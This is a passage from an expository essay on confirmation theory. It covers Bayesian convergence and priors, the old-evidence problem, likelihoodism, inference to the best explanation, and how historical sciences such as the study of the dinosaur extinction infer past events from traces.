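P(H | E₁, …, Eₙ) → 1 if H is true, and → 0 if H is false

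For two people with credences P and Q, the largest gap between P(H | E₁, …, Eₙ) and Q(H | E₁, …, Eₙ), taken over every hypothesis H in the language, also shrinks to zero. The theorem has two main conditions:

- The evidence separates the possibilities. For any two different ways the world might be, some finding will eventually come out one way in the first and another way in the second.
- For the two people to agree in the end, neither may be dogmatic towards the other. Anything to which one gives a probability of zero, the other must too.

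Gaifman and Snir note that both conclusions hold "with probability 1" according to the person's own prior, so the theorem shows that she must be certain that she will reach the truth. They call this an inner justification, which does not justify the prior itself. They add that without further assumptions nobody can estimate how long convergence will take.

### When a condition fails

If Ruth had given the theory a credence of zero, no evidence could have changed her mind, because zero multiplied by any likelihood ratio is still zero. Dogmatism can also be harder to spot. Suppose one person is certain that a coin lands heads exactly 50% of the time and another is certain that it does so 60% of the time. Each gives some probability to every finite series of tosses, so no such series can prove either wrong, and they will go on expecting 50% and 60% forever. Each gives zero probability to the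 long-run frequency the other expects. *Merging and testing opinions* (2014) shows that without the condition that rules this out, there is essentially no merging of opinions.

A person who has never thought of the true theory can become nearly certain of a false one. Suppose a fair coin lands heads 100 times in 200 tosses, and a person has considered only two hypotheses, that it lands heads 40% of the time and that it does so 70% of the time. If she began with even odds, she will end up about 630,000 to 1 in favour of 40%. More tosses will make her surer. Shalizi (2009) worked out general conditions under which credences settle down in this way when every hypothesis under consideration is wrong. In well-behaved cases they settle on whichever hypothesis is closest to the truth, which may still be far from it. The person in the example could give some credence to the catch-all hypothesis that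 none of the listed theories is true, but she would then need to know how probable the evidence is under that hypothesis.

Belot (2013), in *Bayesian Orgulity*, describes a simple case in which the evidence can't distinguish between some hypotheses. Someone watches a coin being tossed to find out whether it favours heads or tails, and whether it is a nickel, a dime or a quarter. The tosses will settle which side it favours, but their results are equally probable for all three kinds of coin, so her relative credences in the three don't change. Likewise, when two scientific theories imply the same observations, the relative credences in them depend entirely on the priors.

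Belot mainly objects that the theorems commit Bayesians to being too confident. Suppose a machine reveals an endless string of 0s and 1s, one digit at a time, and an observer must judge whether the string eventually settles into a repeating pattern. The machine could repeat a pattern until she is nearly sure that it will continue, then break it until she is nearly sure that there is no pattern, and keep alternating forever. Belot shows that observers who are open-minded in a certain sense fail on typical strings, in a mathematical sense of "typical". Yet, given their own credences, they must be certain in advance that they will succeed.

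Adam Elga replies in *Bayesian Humility* (2016) that Bayesians can avoid this arrogance by giving up countable additivity, the rule that a credence in "one of infinitely many exclusive alternatives" must equal the sum of the credences in each. The drawback is that the proofs of the convergence theorems rely on the same rule. *Pride and Probability* weakens the objection in another way, by identifying several classes of problems in which convergence is typical, although sufficiently complex classes always include some in which it isn't. Belot's strings are contrived, but he is right that a person's certainty of reaching the truth is a fact about her own credences and not independent evidence that she will reach it.

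### Where the first credences come from

For many established theories, the evidence is so strong that the choice among reasonable priors hardly matters. In other cases the choice matters a great deal, and Bayesians disagree about what makes a prior reasonable.

Subjective Bayesians allow any coherent prior, including some strange ones. Seeing a hundred black ravens should presumably make people more confident that the next raven will be black, but with some coherent priors it makes them less confident. Someone who is sure that a box holds 100 black balls and 100 white ones will rightly become less confident that the next ball will be black with each black ball she removes, and coherence doesn't forbid thinking of ravens in the same way. Subjectivists reply that shared evidence will bring people's beliefs closer together. *Algorithmic randomness and the weak merging of computable probability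 measures* (2025) describes such agreement as arguably our best available substitute for objectivity. Colin Howson compared Bayesian reasoning to deductive logic, which shows what follows from premises but not which premises to accept. The comparison seems fair, but it implies that Bayesian rules alone cannot justify confidence in a theory.

Objective Bayesians want unbiased priors. Their basic tool is the classical rule of dividing credence equally among the possibilities, but this rule gave three different answers for the cube factory. Harold Jeffreys and Edwin Jaynes looked for priors that stay the same when the description changes. For a square with sides between 1 and 4 centimetres, they would spread credence evenly over the logarithm of the length. The probability that the side is at most 2 centimetres is then log 2 / log 4, or 1/2. This is the same as the probability that the area,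 which lies between 1 and 16 square centimetres, is at most 4, and log 4 / log 16 is also 1/2.

This removes the contradiction for the square. It can't assign probabilities for the factory, whose cubes could have sides of any length down to zero, because the logarithm then has no lower limit and probability spread evenly over it can't add up to 1. It is also hard to see how the method would apply to rival theories, since changing units doesn't turn Newton's theory of gravity into Einstein's.

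Another proposal, which Jeffreys and the mathematician Dorothy Wrinch suggested in 1921, is to give simpler laws higher priors. Popper objected that a straight line is a special case of a parabola, so a law of the simpler form can't be more probable. The usual answer is to compare the straight line with a parabola that actually curves, since the two then exclude each other and either may have the higher prior. Ray Solomonoff later defined simplicity precisely. In his theory, a hypothesis gets a weight of about 2^(−L), where L is the length in binary digits of the shortest computer program that produces its predictions. A hypothesis whose program is ten digits longer starts with about a thousandth of the weight. But L depends on the programming language, much as Carnap's degrees of support depended on the language used to state a hypothesis, and nobody has shown that the world is more likely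 to be simple.

Part of the preference for simplicity can be justified without such a prior. Suppose one theory implies that a planet's orbit shifts by 43 units a century. Another contains an adjustable quantity that could make the shift any whole number from 1 to 100, and gives no reason to expect one value over another. If astronomers find a shift of 43, the likelihood ratio is 100 in favour of the first theory, because the second theory's probability is spread evenly over 100 values, 99 of which didn't occur. That ratio still depends on someone's decision to spread the probability evenly.

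Others would use explanatory power as a guide to priors, or would judge priors by the credences they lead to after new evidence. Hanti Lin discusses the second approach in *The Problem of the Priors, or Posteriors?* (2025). It starts with requirements on a person's credences after various possible findings, for example that they eventually settle on the truth, and then works back to the priors that would meet those requirements. Carnap had already complained that a requirement about the long run puts no limit on anyone's credences today. Such a requirement can still rule out some priors, and other requirements may narrow down the rest.

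A more modest approach is to accept that there is no single right prior and use a range. If the reasonable prior odds on a theory run from 1:1000 to 1:1, Ruth's and Omar's evidence raises them to between 100:1 and 100,000:1. Anyone who starts within that range can then conclude that the theory is at least 99% probable. This works only if people can agree on a range that excludes zero, but they may find that easier than agreeing on a single number.

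### Mercury and the problem of old evidence

The point of Mercury's orbit closest to the Sun, its perihelion, slowly moves around the Sun. The pull of the other planets explains most of this movement, but astronomers had known since 1859 that some of it was unexplained, about 43 arcseconds per century by later measurements. In November 1915 Einstein calculated that general relativity implies this same amount. He took the result as strong support for his theory, and so did many physicists after him.

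In 1980 the philosopher Clark Glymour argued that Bayesians cannot explain why. Einstein was already certain of the discrepancy E, so his credence in it was 1. Anything to which he gave a credence of 1 must also have had a credence of 1 given his theory H. Bayes' theorem then gives

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E) = 1 × P(H) / 1 = P(H)

On the Bayesian view, evidence that everybody already knows can't raise anyone's credence in a new theory. John Earman argued that Einstein's case also counts against conditionalization itself, the rule for updating credences on new evidence, because Einstein rightly changed his credence without making any new observation.

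Daniel Garber answered in 1983 that Einstein did learn something in 1915 on which he could conditionalize: that his theory implies the extra 43 arcseconds per century in Mercury's precession. But "H implies E" is a logical truth, so the rules of probability require a credence of 1 in it from the start. Garber relaxed the rules by treating the statement as a simple claim whose truth a person might not know. This is a sensible concession, since no physicist can see all the consequences of a theory. Earman objected with the case of a student who hears that relativity accounts for Mercury's precession before she learns anything else about the theory. She had no earlier, lower credence in this fact to raise, but she is still right to think less of Newton's theory.

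Stephan Hartmann and Branden Fitelson improved on Garber's answer in 2015. Let X be the claim that relativity adequately explains Mercury's motion, and Y the claim that its best rival does. They assume that a scientist's credence in relativity would be at least as high in either case where X is true (with or without Y) as in either case where X is false, and higher in most of these comparisons. Her credence in relativity given X is a weighted average of the two values where X is true, and her credence given not-X is a weighted average of the two where X is false. The first average is therefore higher whatever the weights, so learning X raises her credence in relativity. This argument works even if she never doubted the 43 arcseconds and doesn't treat explanation as logical implication.

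Howson instead held that a person assessing the support for relativity should ask how probable she would have found the discrepancy if she had not known about it. This gives a sensible result in many cases, including that of Earman's student. But it may be impossible to say what Einstein would have believed if nobody had noticed anything odd about Mercury's orbit, since he might not have developed the same theory. Howson's answer doesn't really compete with those of Garber and of Hartmann and Fitelson, because they explain why Einstein's confidence rose in 1915, whereas he tries to explain why Mercury's orbit still supports relativity today.

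Einstein's theory was also new, and conditionalization has no rule for adding a theory to the list. One proposal is to keep the ratios between the old theories. If a physicist's credences in two theories are in the ratio 1:2 and she thinks of a third, the ratio becomes 1:2:x, where she has to choose x. Sylvia Wenmackers and Jan-Willem Romeijn developed this idea in detail. *On the truth-convergence of open-minded Bayesianism* shows that their version loses the guarantee of converging on the true hypothesis, and offers a revised version that keeps a form of that guarantee.

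### Keeping the likelihoods and dropping the priors

Most of these difficulties concern either the priors or a person's credence in evidence she already has. Likelihoodists avoid both by using only the likelihood ratio. In *Statistical Evidence* (1997), the statistician Richard Royall separated the question of what the data show from the questions of what to believe and what to do. He answered the first with the law of likelihood, under which evidence E favours H₁ over H₂ if P(E | H₁) is greater than P(E | H₂), and their ratio measures how strongly.

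The 1919 eclipse is a good example. If the errors followed a bell curve, the result from Principe favoured Einstein's figure of 1.75 arcseconds over the Newtonian 0.87 by about 3.7 to 1, and the result from the 4-inch telescope at Sobral favoured it by about 80 million to 1. Dyson and Eddington could have agreed on these ratios whatever they thought of relativity beforehand. The Sobral ratio deserves little trust at face value, for the same reason as the results from laboratories that shared a reference sample. If there was one chance in 1,000 that an unnoticed fault would produce the kind of result Einstein predicted even if the Newtonian figure was correct, the ratio can't be much more than 1,000.

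Likelihood ratios are also hard to abuse when both hypotheses are specified in advance. If H₂ is true, the probability of getting evidence that favours H₁ by a factor of k or more is at most 1/k. This is because each result that favours H₁ that strongly is at least k times as probable under H₁ as under H₂. The total probability of these results under H₁ can't exceed 1, so under H₂ it can't exceed 1/k. This is an error rate of the kind Neyman wanted, and it requires no prior.

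A hypothesis made up to fit a result can have a higher likelihood than one proposed beforehand. A theory invented after the eclipse to predict a deflection of exactly 1.98 arcseconds would have a likelihood about 2.3 times that of Einstein's on the Sobral measurement. Royall discussed a similar case with playing cards. If someone shuffles an ordinary-looking deck and turns over the ace of diamonds, the result favours the hypothesis that all 52 cards are aces of diamonds over the hypothesis that the deck is normal, by 52 to 1. Royall accepted that the card is evidence for the trick deck. He held that people still have good reason to believe the deck is normal, and a Bayesian would call that reason a prior.

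The philosopher Elliott Sober uses prior probabilities when frequencies can supply them, as when doctors know how common a disease is in a patient's population. He thinks nothing can supply them for a theory such as general relativity, so he compares only likelihoods. The comparison has to be with a specific rival, because averaging over every alternative to relativity would require a prior probability for each.

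A likelihoodist can therefore report how strongly genetic data favour common ancestry over a specified hypothesis of separate origins, but she can't say that common ancestry is probably true or that no third hypothesis would do better.

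## The view that explanatory power justifies belief

Biologists became confident of common ancestry long before anyone could calculate likelihoods from genetic data. Charles Darwin argued for it by showing how much it explained. Unborn calves, for example, have upper teeth that never cut through the gum, and many beetles have shrivelled wings under wing-covers that don't open. He thought these useless parts were inexplicable if a creator had made each species separately, but easy to understand if the animals had inherited them from ancestors that used them.

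The first edition of *On the Origin of Species* (1859) presented such facts without defending this way of arguing from them. According to Darwin Online's comparison of the editions, Darwin added in 1860 that he could not believe that a false theory would explain so many large classes of facts. In the sixth edition (1872) he changed this to "It can hardly be supposed that a false theory would explain" them "in so satisfactory a manner". He also answered critics who called this "an unsafe method of arguing". He wrote that people use it to judge everyday events, that great scientists had used it to arrive at the wave theory of light, and that people had believed that the Earth rotates when they had hardly any direct evidence of it.

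Darwin's two examples turned out differently. The Earth does rotate. Light does behave as a wave, but physicists later gave up the ether, the substance they had thought must carry the waves. A theory's explanatory success can therefore be a good reason to believe one part of it but not another.

### From consilience to the best explanation

The English philosopher William Whewell had already named what impressed Darwin. He called it a "consilience of inductions" when a hypothesis formed to explain one class of facts also explained facts of a different kind. "No accident could give rise to such an extraordinary coincidence," he wrote in 1847. Coko says that John Herschel and many other nineteenth-century philosophers used similar arguments.

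*On The Evidential Import of Unification* (Myrvold, 2016) discusses a famous argument of this kind, the physicist Jean Perrin's argument for the existence of atoms. If matter consists of atoms, one can calculate Avogadro's number, the number of molecules in a standard amount of a substance, from 13 different phenomena, including the jittering of tiny grains in water and the blue of the sky. Perrin found that the 13 results agreed to within experimental error. If matter were continuous, there would be no such number to measure and no reason for the results to agree.

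Whewell thought that consilience made a hypothesis certain. This goes too far, because a false theory may share with the true one the feature that makes the facts agree.

In 1965 the American philosopher Gilbert Harman introduced the phrase "inference to the best explanation" for accepting a hypothesis because it would explain the evidence better than its rivals. A detective reasons this way when she blames the butler because his guilt explains all the clues better than any other story. Harman argued that even simple generalizations depend on such reasoning. After seeing only black ravens, we may conclude that all ravens are black only if this explains the observations better than alternatives, such as the hypothesis that people have looked only where the black ones live.

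The philosopher Peter Lipton pointed out that the "best" explanation can mean either the likeliest, which is the one most probably true, or the loveliest, which is the one that would give the most understanding if it were true. The claim that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive power" is very likely but explains almost nothing. A conspiracy theory may give a single explanation for dozens of puzzling events and still be very unlikely. If "best" means likeliest, the rule of believing the best explanation amounts to believing what is probably true, which doesn't help us find out what that is. Lipton therefore defended the claim that loveliness is a guide to likeliness. He also raised the objection that we have no guarantee that the loveliest explanations are true in our world.

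### Scope, simplicity and mechanism

Philosophers call the features that make an explanation lovely explanatory virtues. The usual lists include scope, simplicity, mechanism and unification.

A theory with wide scope explains many kinds of facts. Explaining them supports the theory only if they would have been less probable were the theory false. Someone who holds that each species has whatever features its creator wanted can account for the calf's hidden teeth, but could have accounted for their absence just as easily. Common ancestry gives a reason to expect such remnants of ancestors' features. Wide scope also has a drawback, since, as Popper pointed out, a theory doesn't become more probable by saying more.

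Simplicity is harder to justify. Rheticus, a pupil of Copernicus, argued that God would not use several motions where one was enough, just as a clockmaker would not add unnecessary wheels. Myrvold (2003), in *A Bayesian Account of the Virtue of Unification*, replies that nature as we observe it is a mixture of economy and excess. The historian Thomas Kuhn pointed out that Copernicus's full system, like Ptolemy's older Earth-centred one, needed more than thirty circles.

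An example adapted from Myrvold's 2016 paper shows how preferring simple explanations can mislead. A patient has a fever and a rash. Either one disease causes both, or she has two unrelated diseases that cause one symptom each. The symptoms are equally probable in both cases. If each of the three diseases affects one person in 1,000, one person in a million has the two unrelated ones, so the single disease is 1,000 times as probable. But suppose the single disease affects one person in a million and each of the others affects one in 100. Then one person in 10,000 has both of the others, so the two-disease explanation is 100 times as probable, and a doctor who always prefers one cause to two will usually be wrong about such patients.

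Simplicity has a better defence when people fit curves to data. Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober argued in 1994 that a very flexible family of curves tends to fit errors in the measurements, so a simpler family often predicts new data better. This advantage shrinks as measurements become more numerous or more precise, and it does not depend on nature being simple.

A mechanism is an account of how a cause produces its effect. Adding one makes a theory more credible if there is separate evidence that the mechanism works. Darwin could point to breeders, who had greatly changed pigeons by choosing which birds to mate. But a detailed mechanism that nobody has checked makes a theory less probable, since every added step may be wrong. Scientists can be right to accept a theory without a mechanism. Darwin noted that nobody could explain the essence of gravity, and that Leibniz had accused Newton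 of introducing "occult qualities and miracles into philosophy".

### Unification and two lists of coin tosses

Myrvold argues that unification and simplicity can both add to the support a theory gets from the evidence. On his account, a theory unifies two facts if it makes them informative about each other.

Suppose someone receives two lists of ten coin tosses, and both read HHHTTHTHHT. Hypothesis A is that both lists record the same ten tosses of a fair coin. Hypothesis B is that each list records ten tosses of a separate fair coin. Any particular list has a probability of 1/1,024 under either hypothesis, so neither list on its own favours A or B. Under A, the second list must match the first, so the probability of the pair is also 1/1,024. Under B, the lists are independent, so the probability of the pair is 1/1,024 × 1/1,024. Together, the two lists favour A by 1,024 to 1.

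For any hypothesis H and findings E₁ and E₂,

P(E₁ & E₂ | H) = P(E₁ | H) × P(E₂ | H) × M(H)

where M(H) is how many times more probable one finding becomes, under H, once the other is known. If neither tells us anything about the other, M is 1. Here M is 1,024 for A and 1 for B. Myrvold uses the logarithm of M to base 2, which is 10 for A and 0 for B. Dividing the equation for A by the equation for B gives

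P(E₁ & E₂ | A) / P(E₁ & E₂ | B) = [P(E₁ | A) / P(E₁ | B)] × [P(E₂ | A) / P(E₂ | B)] × [M(A) / M(B)]

The last factor is what unification contributes. It follows from the rules of probability, so nobody needs to assume beforehand that nature is unified.

Myrvold's main historical case is the motion of the planets. Seen from the Earth, Mars takes 1.88 years to travel around the sky, and about every 2.14 years it stops and moves backwards for a while. In a basic Earth-centred system, Mars moves on a small circle whose centre moves along a large one. An astronomer can choose the speeds of the two motions separately, so knowing the 1.88-year period doesn't help to predict the 2.14-year interval. If the planets orbit the Sun, Mars seems to move backwards when the Earth overtakes it. The Earth completes one orbit a year and Mars completes 1/1.88, or about 0.532. The Earth therefore gains 0.468 of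 an orbit each year and overtakes Mars every 1/0.468 years, or about 2.14. If an astronomer using the Earth-centred system would have found 50 different intervals equally probable (an invented figure), the match favours the Sun-centred system by 50 to 1. The other planets provide further matches.

Ptolemy knew about this pattern and built it into his system by requiring the planets' extra motions to keep pace with the Sun. His system then fitted the observations just as well. Myrvold answers that this version deserved a much lower prior credence, since nothing else in the system gave a reason to expect the pattern. In the example, the requirement picks out one interval from 50, so the lower prior exactly cancels the better fit. Similarly, someone could say that two separate coins happened to land the same way ten times in a row, but this was very improbable before the tosses.

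The philosopher Marc Lange objected that a real common origin matters, not just whether facts are informative about each other. His example was Einstein's hypothesis that light comes in separate packets, or quanta. Someone could instead suppose that light behaves exactly as if it came in quanta, but only by coincidence. Both hypotheses connect the same phenomena, but Einstein thought the phenomena supported the first better. Myrvold attributes the difference to the coincidence's low prior probability. This seems right, since the two hypotheses imply the same observations.

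Other philosophers think Myrvold's account is incomplete. Forster, in *Discussion*, accepts that it captures an important feature of unified theories, but thinks their advantage is better understood as predictive accuracy. Castellani, Dardashti and Dawid, in *Unification and Surprise*, argue that Myrvold takes too narrow a view of evidence, and that observations outside a theory's intended domain can also matter.

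Even strong unification may leave the main question open. In the system of the Danish astronomer Tycho Brahe, the planets orbit the Sun while the Sun orbits the Earth. Tycho's system connects the two figures for Mars as well as Copernicus's does, so the match was no evidence that the Earth moves. Ptolemy also had a reason to give a moving Earth a low prior, because he believed that a turning Earth would leave clouds and thrown objects behind.

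### Van Fraassen's sure-loss argument

Under some versions of inference to the best explanation, a person should update on the evidence by Bayes' theorem and then give extra credence to the hypothesis that best explains it. In *Laws and Symmetry* (1989), Bas van Fraassen argued that anyone who follows such a rule can be led to accept a series of bets that guarantees a loss.

Suppose a machine makes equal numbers of fair pennies and crooked ones, and the crooked ones land heads 75% of the time. Clara takes a penny at random and is about to toss it. The probability of heads is 5/8, and if the penny lands heads, the probability that it is crooked rises from 50% to 60%. But Clara thinks crookedness would explain heads better than chance would, so she plans to raise her credence that the penny is crooked to 70% if it lands heads.

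Before the toss, a bookmaker who knows her plan can offer her bets like those in Lewis's argument for conditionalization. He pays her $60 for a ticket that pays $100 if the penny is crooked, and they agree to cancel the sale if it lands tails. If it lands heads, she values the ticket at $70, and he sells it back to her at that price, so she loses $10. By adding a small side bet on heads, at odds she considers fair, he can ensure that she loses money whichever way the penny lands.

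Igor Douven replied in 2013 that Clara's way of changing her credences leads to this loss only if she also accepts every bet that looks fair at the time, without considering which bets she will accept later. If she thinks ahead, she can refuse to sell the ticket. Douven also questioned whether Bayesian updating is always the better way to reach the truth. In simulated coin tosses, reasoners who gave a bonus to the best explanation often became confident of the true hypothesis sooner than Bayesian reasoners did.

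Douven's first point is a good answer to the threat of losing money, but Clara's credence is still too high. Among pennies that have landed heads once, 60% are crooked. If we count a crooked penny as 1 and a fair one as 0, the average squared error is 0.24 for a credence of 60% and 0.25 for a credence of 70%. The bonus makes her credence more accurate when the penny is crooked but less accurate when it is fair. Someone who badly needs an early answer may accept that trade, but the need gives them no evidence about whether the penny is crooked.

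Van Fraassen's argument does not apply to Myrvold's account of unification, because that account gives unifying hypotheses no bonus beyond the credence a Bayesian would already give them. Myrvold illustrates this in a footnote with a preacher who urges a Bayesian to raise his credence in unifying hypotheses, but only by as much as he would anyway.

Van Fraassen also objected that the best explanation anyone has thought of may be the best of a bad lot.

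### Roche and Sober's argument

Roche and Sober (2013), in *Explanatoriness is evidentially irrelevant*, reject the bonus without relying on bets. Let H be a hypothesis, O an observation, and E the claim that H would explain O if both were true. They hold that

P(H | O and E) = P(H | O)

so that once a person knows O and has taken it into account, learning E should not change her credence in H. They say that O "screens off" E from H.

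Roche and Sober give an example about smoking. Suppose that in a large survey of people over 50, 30% had been heavy smokers before that age, but 80% of those who later got lung cancer had been. (The percentages are invented.) We learn that Joe, who was not in the survey, got lung cancer after 50. Our credence that he had smoked heavily should rise from 30% to 80%. We then learn that if he did smoke heavily, his smoking would explain his cancer. Roche and Sober say that our credence should stay at 80%.

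The statistician R. A. Fisher suggested that a gene might cause both the desire to smoke and lung cancer. If he had been right, Joe's smoking would not have explained his cancer, but the survey would still have given a probability of 80%. The cause does matter for other purposes, such as prevention. Persuading people to stop smoking should reduce the number of cases if smoking causes cancer, but not if Fisher's gene does.

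Kevin McCain and Ted Poston accept the equation for cases like Joe's but deny that it holds everywhere. They argue that general relativity became more probable when Einstein found that it explained the movement of Mercury's perihelion, although no frequency was available. Roche and Sober (2014) reply in *Explanatoriness and evidence* that the theory became more probable because it implied the observation. Once a physicist has used this implication to work out P(H | O), they say, learning that it is also an explanation gives her no further reason to believe the theory. They grant that someone who hadn't noticed the implication might discover it by hearing that the theory explains the observation.

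McCain and Poston also argue that explanations can make a credence more resilient, meaning less likely to change in response to new evidence. In *The Evidential Impact of Explanatory Considerations*, they imagine an urn containing 1,000 "x-spheres", some blue and some red. Sally knows that the spheres would explode if there were more of one colour than the other. Tom doesn't know this. They see ten spheres drawn at random, five of each colour, and both think the next one has a 50% probability of being blue. Someone puts the spheres back and draws ten more, all blue. Tom should now expect blue more strongly, but Sally should stay at 50%.

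Roche and Sober reply that Sally's credence is stable because she knows the numbers must be equal, and that having an explanation adds nothing to this stability. They seem to be right. If a reliable friend had counted the spheres and told her there were 500 of each colour, her credence would have been just as stable, even if she had no idea why the numbers were equal. Resilience is still important, because a 50% credence that ten draws could overturn is a less secure basis for a decision than a stable one.

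Their argument has a different gap. The survey is relevant to Joe only if smoking and cancer are connected, whether directly or through a gene. If the pattern in the survey were due to chance, it would be no guide to people outside the survey. A larger survey makes chance a less credible explanation, but we are then judging what best explains the pattern, as Harman said we do with ravens. So explanation may help to settle the probabilities, even if it adds nothing once they are settled.

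### Using explanations to estimate probabilities

Lipton came to a similar view. People are often bad at judging likelihoods and find it easier to ask what would explain something. He suggested that explanatory considerations can be "an effective surrogate for certain components of the Bayesian calculation". A doctor who can't say how probable a rash is given some disease can still ask whether that disease would produce a rash, and how. On this view, by thinking about explanations, the doctor may reach exactly the credences that Bayes' theorem recommends. Cabrera, in *Why It's Irrelevant Whether Explanatoriness Is Evidentially Irrelevant*, argues that even if Roche and Sober's claim is correct, inference to the best explanation and Bayesianism can both be right.

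It is less clear that explanations can help set priors. Roche and Sober point out that the hypothesis that Joe smoked heavily would explain a lot if he has cancer and very little if he doesn't. They see no reason for this to make the hypothesis's prior high or low before anyone knows whether he has cancer. Myrvold is also sceptical, because people who rightly give an unexplained coincidence a low prior are only giving little credence to something they consider improbable. But people rarely start with no information. A doctor who knows which diseases are common, or a biologist who knows what breeders have achieved, can use this knowledge to judge whether a proposed cause is plausible.

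Lange rejects the attempt to fit inference to the best explanation into Bayesianism in this way. In *A false dichotomy in denying explanatoriness any role in confirmation* (2023), he argues that explanation has a special role in confirmation and that Roche and Sober have failed to rule this out. Lipton's proposal doesn't require such a role, but it does require people's sense of a good explanation to match the probabilities reasonably well. That match can fail badly with conspiracy theories, because a story that connects everything can make people forget how improbable it was to begin with. Myrvold advises correcting the explanatory judgement by the Bayesian one wherever the two disagree.

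Darwin saw that descent from an ancestor with working teeth gave a reason to expect a calf's hidden teeth, and that the separate creation of each species gave none. He could see this even though he had no way to calculate how probable the teeth would be under separate creation. This is a judgement about likelihoods, but it is too rough to determine whether we should be 90% or 99.9% confident of common ancestry.

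## The view that the past is known through its traces

A calf's hidden teeth are a trace, a present effect from which people can infer a past event. Fossils, rock layers and the gene sequences in mitochondria are traces too. Some scientists doubt that traces are good enough evidence. Henry Gee, an editor of the journal *Nature*, wrote in 1999 that hypotheses about the remote past "can never be tested by experiment, and so they are unscientific". The philosopher Carol Cleland replied in *Historical science, experimental science, and the scientific method* (2001) that scientists who study the past test hypotheses in a different way, which is no worse than experiment.

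### Rival hypotheses and a smoking gun

An experimenter who wants to know whether copper expands when heated can heat many pieces of copper, change the other conditions one at a time, and try again without the heat. Cleland thinks most of this work guards against false positives and false negatives. A geologist who wants to know what killed the dinosaurs can't repeat the event. On Cleland's account, the geologist first proposes several rival hypotheses, each of which would explain a puzzling set of traces, and then looks for a "smoking gun", a further trace that one hypothesis explains better than the others.

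A smoking gun favours one hypothesis only over the others that somebody has proposed. Cleland (2002) points out in *Methodological and Epistemic Differences between Historical Science and Experimental Science* that a new hypothesis or a new trace can always reopen the question. So van Fraassen's worry about the best of a bad lot applies here too.

### What killed the dinosaurs

About 65 or 66 million years ago, at the end of the Cretaceous period, the dinosaurs died out along with an estimated 75 to 85% of all species. Cleland (2011), in *Prediction and Explanation in Historical Natural Science*, lists the explanations that paleontologists took seriously before 1980, including a pandemic, climate change, volcanic eruptions, a nearby supernova, a meteorite impact, and "evolutionary senescence", the idea that a group of species can grow old as an animal does. Most paleontologists suspected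 that nobody would ever know which was right.

A thin layer of clay marks the end of the Cretaceous in rocks all over the world. The geologist Walter Alvarez wanted to know how long this clay took to build up. His father Luis, a physicist, suggested measuring its iridium, a metal that reaches the Earth in meteorite dust at a known, steady rate. They expected very little. In 1980 they reported about ten parts per billion, against a normal level of about 0.3, and later tests found an excess at sites around the world.

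Iridium is rare in the Earth's crust because most of it sank into the interior as the planet formed. Asteroids and comets often contain more of it, but so does the Earth's mantle, and volcanoes can bring mantle material to the surface. At about the time of the extinctions, lava was spreading over at least a million square kilometres of India. The two main possible sources of the iridium were therefore an impact and volcanic eruptions. In 1984 geologists reported that the clay also contained quartz grains with a cross-hatched pattern of fractures, which form only under enormous pressure. At the time, people knew of such "shocked" quartz only from meteorite craters and the sites of nuclear explosions. Some geologists suggested that violent eruptions could also produce it, but fieldwork did not support this.

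| Trace | What it counted against | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| Excess iridium | Explanations involving neither an impact nor huge eruptions | Which of the two produced it |
| Shocked quartz | Eruptions as the source of the unusual clay | Whether the impact caused the extinctions |
| Chicxulub crater in Mexico, roughly 200 km across | Little that geologists still took seriously | Whether the impact caused the extinctions |
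| Ammonite, pollen and fern fossils | A decline that was complete before the impact | Why some species survived |

The crater was less important as evidence than people often suppose. Failing to find one would hardly have counted against an impact, because sea covers most of the Earth and the movement of the sea floor would almost certainly have destroyed an ocean crater. Geologists would also have had difficulty connecting a single crater with a worldwide extinction if they had not already found the iridium and quartz.

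Paleontologists took longer to accept that the impact had killed the dinosaurs. The fossil record was too coarse to distinguish extinctions within a few years from extinctions spread over 10,000 years or more, and some fossils suggested that many groups were already dying out. The paleontologist Peter Ward then found that ammonites, sea animals with coiled shells, were abundant right up to the clay and absent above it. Other researchers found plenty of pollen from flowering plants up to the clay and many fern spores just above it. Ferns quickly colonize devastated land, as they did after Mount St Helens erupted.

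Scientists could judge the likelihoods from repeatable events, as with mutations and common ancestry, without having to work out how often asteroids cause mass extinctions. They could study many rocks, volcanoes and craters to learn where iridium comes from and what fractures quartz.

The iridium did not refute the pandemic hypothesis, since disease could have killed the dinosaurs shortly before an asteroid arrived. According to Cleland, scientists stopped talking about it. They had good reason to, because it now required a coincidence. Suppose impacts this large happen once every 100 million years (an invented figure). The probability that one would fall within a given 10,000-year period, such as the one in which an unrelated pandemic killed the dinosaurs, is then about 1 in 10,000. This reasoning is weaker against the Indian eruptions, because there is separate evidence that they happened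 at about the right time. Shocked quartz is good evidence that an asteroid struck, but it can't show that the eruptions did no harm.

### Why past events leave so many traces

Cleland explains the success of this method by a fact about the physical world that the philosopher David Lewis called the asymmetry of overdetermination. When a baseball breaks a window, it scatters glass across the room, and any of many small handfuls of the pieces would be enough to work out what happened. Similarly, a murderer who wants to leave no evidence has to remove footprints, fingerprints, flakes of skin and disturbed dust, and removing one doesn't remove the others. Before the crime, he could have prevented all of these traces by not firing the gun.

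A few present facts rarely settle what will happen in the future. A short circuit may start a fire that destroys a house, but only if there is something flammable nearby and no sprinkler puts it out. Geologists are confident from the ash left behind that a huge eruption took place at Yellowstone 2.1 million years ago, but they can't say when Vesuvius will next erupt. An eruption requires many conditions, not all of them well understood, and geologists have no traces of a future eruption to examine.

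Cleland traces the asymmetry to two physical regularities. One is the second law of thermodynamics, by which systems tend to become less ordered, so broken windows don't reassemble themselves. The other is that waves spread outwards from their source. If someone drops a stone into a still pond, an observer can work out where it landed from a short stretch of ripple, but anyone wanting to hide the splash would have to smooth the whole pond.

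Lewis held that an event leaves many separate sets of traces, each of which, given the laws of nature, guarantees that the event happened. This seems too strong for any set that scientists collect, because someone might have scattered broken glass on purpose. Cleland accepts that a weaker version may be the true one, in which many small sets of traces are likely to exist and each makes the event highly probable, though she doesn't say how probable.

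The Cretaceous clay fits the weaker version well. It also contains tiny glass droplets, large amounts of soot, and carbon molecules that enclose gases from space. Cleland argues that geologists would have had excellent grounds for believing in the impact even without the iridium. Unlike the results from laboratories that shared a reference sample, these traces would not all be undermined by a single mistake. An error about where iridium comes from, for example, would not affect what geologists know about quartz.

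### When matching traces have a common cause

Many inferences from traces rest on the idea that a surprising match has a single origin. Hans Reichenbach, whose advice about reference classes came up earlier, made this into a principle in 1956. Two events A and B are correlated if they occur together more often than they would by chance:

P(A & B) > P(A) × P(B)

If neither causes the other, Reichenbach held, they have a common cause C. Once we know that C happened, learning about A tells us nothing more about B:

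P(A & B | C) = P(A | C) × P(B | C)

The same holds once we know that C didn't happen.

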